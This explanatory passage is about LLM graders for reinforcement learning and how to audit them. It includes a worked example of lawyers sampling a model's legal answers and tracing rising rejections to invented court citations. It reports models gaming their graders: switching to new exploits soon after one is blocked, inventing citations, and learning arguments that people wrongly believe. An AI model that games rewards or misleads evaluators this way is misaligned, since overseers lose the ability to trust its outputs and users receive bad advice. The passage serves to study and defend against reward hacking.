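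For web pages, one team had a program click, scroll and fill in forms before a model judged the result. Unlike judges given only code and screenshots, this interactive judge did not encourage the model being trained to write longer and longer code. Other judges for web pages ranked eight models much as people did, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of pairwise comparisons. Ties may explain some of that low agreement. Still, a judge can rank models well enough for a leaderboard and give poor guidance about which of two answers to reinforce.

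The best grader also depends on how the organisation uses the scores. When the team compared judges of whole software projects, Qwen 3.7 Plus picked the best of up to four attempts 67.3% of the time, compared with 54.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the projects DeepSeek rated at least 8 out of 10 passed slightly more tests on average than those Qwen rated at least 8. Picking the best attempt matters more for reinforcement learning, which compares answers with each other, while reserving high scores for good projects matters more for choosing examples to imitate.

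More detailed instructions helped these judges only up to a point. With early versions of the instructions, the judges sometimes repaired the code before grading it or discounted failed tests. Three rounds of revision raised the share of correct choices from 57.9% to 67.4%, but a fourth, which added long lists of prohibitions, lowered it to 59.6%. Repeated runs with a related model varied by about 10 points, so chance may explain part of the drop.

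The team concludes from its experiments that no fixed reward stays effective as a policy improves, and that developers must keep rebuilding the grader. One company's experiments can't show that this is true of every task, and the reward for a boxed mathematical answer has needed little rebuilding. Frequent revision also carries a risk. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can develop the same blind spots. An organisation is unlikely to notice them if it uses one family of models to write the answers, grade them and revise the grader.

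### A worked audit

Suppose a company trains a model to answer legal questions, and an automatic grader accepts or rejects each answer. At one checkpoint, lawyers review a random sample of 400 accepted answers and reject 60, or 15%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400), or 3.5 points. At a later checkpoint, the score has risen, but the lawyers reject 96 of another 400 accepted answers, or 24%, plus or minus 4.2 points.

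The rejection rate has risen by 9 points, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase. The grader's acceptance is now weaker evidence that an answer is good. The audit doesn't yet show whether the model has become worse, because that also depends on how many answers the grader accepts. Here are two possibilities for every 1,000 answers.

| Checkpoint | Accepted | Accepted and good | Accepted and bad |
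|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 500 | 425 | 75 |
| Later, if acceptance rose to 55% | 550 | 418 | 132 |
| Later, if acceptance rose to 70% | 700 | 532 | 168 |

With 55% acceptance, training has produced slightly fewer good accepted answers and many more bad ones. With 70%, it has added 107 good answers and 93 bad ones. The lawyers should also read a sample of rejected answers, because some of them may be good. The company also needs that sample to calculate the false-positive rate, which depends on how many bad answers the grader rejected.

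People's criteria shift as they read, so the lawyers may have become stricter in the second month, which could produce the same figures. To rule this out, the company can use the same questions at both checkpoints, mix the answers together and hide which checkpoint each came from. Giving some answers to two lawyers would show how much they disagree. If the disagreement is steady, it affects both checkpoints about equally, so the 9-point rise is more trustworthy than either rate alone.

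Next, somebody has to read the rejected answers and sort them by fault. Suppose 8 of the first 60 cited a court case that doesn't exist, and 50 of the later 96 did. Other faults fell from 52 to 46, so invented cases account for the whole rise. The company can return to the earlier checkpoint, add a program that looks up every case, and run the new grader on the stored answers to see what it catches and what it wrongly rejects. If all the faults had increased evenly instead, no single patch would help, and the company would need a different grader or an earlier stopping point.

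The next audit should follow soon after training resumes. When Lyu and colleagues blocked an exploit, the policy sometimes started using another only 10 or 20 steps later. Between audits, the company could monitor signals that take less work to measure, such as the self-internalization gap if it uses rubrics. If it has to keep training with an unrepaired fault, inoculation prompting may limit what else the model learns from exploiting it.

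### Why the audit must stay out of the reward

The 800 verdicts from lawyers are informative as an audit because the policy has never been rewarded for pleasing these lawyers. If their verdicts became the reward, the policy could learn whatever leads them to accept a bad answer, as Wen and colleagues' model learned to write arguments that people wrongly believed. The rejection rate would then fall whether or not the advice improved, and the company would have no separate way to check whether it had.

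The best of several audit results is partly luck, so using the audit to choose between checkpoints also weakens it, though much less. The company should therefore audit the chosen checkpoint on a fresh sample and report that result.

Audits inevitably have some influence on training, because they are useful only if they can lead to repairs. The program that looks up court cases makes the lawyers' objection part of the reward, and the model may then learn to cite real cases that don't support its point. Still, a handful of repairs gives the model far less to exploit than millions of rewards would. Using new questions for each audit, and occasionally new lawyers, keeps the check fairly independent.

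### What checking costs, and when to accept a flawed proxy

Expert time limits how much of this checking the company can do. The experts in *GDPval* took 109 minutes on average to review a task for the first time, which cost about $86 at median wages. Patwardhan and colleagues think those wages understate what such experienced people cost. If the legal answers took as long, the two audits would take about 1,450 hours and cost about $69,000. Reading 100 answers per checkpoint would cost a quarter as much, but the margin of error on the 9-point rise would grow to about 11 points, and the company couldn't tell the rise from chance.

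Checking every output of a deployed model can cancel most of its benefit. GPT-5 finished the *GDPval* tasks about 90 times faster than professionals, but if a professional reviews each result and redoes the ones that fall short, the work is only 1.12 times faster than without the model. Most organisations will therefore rely on a proxy for most outputs and have experts check only samples.

A flawed proxy can be a reasonable choice. Plesner and colleagues' model lost little accuracy when the grader made random errors at a moderate rate. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee requires only a proxy that correlates with quality in ordinary outputs and a limit on how far training moves the policy.

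How much error to accept depends on who receives the bad outputs. In the last row of the audit table, training added 107 good answers and 93 bad ones. A lawyer who reads every draft before using it might welcome that result, since she loses only a few minutes on a bad draft. The same result would be poor if the answers went straight to people deciding whether to sign a contract. The audit can also miss rare harms. If one accepted answer in 1,000 contained a disastrous mistake, a sample of 400 would miss it about two times in three, so the company would have to look for that mistake deliberately or have a person check the answers before they reach the client.
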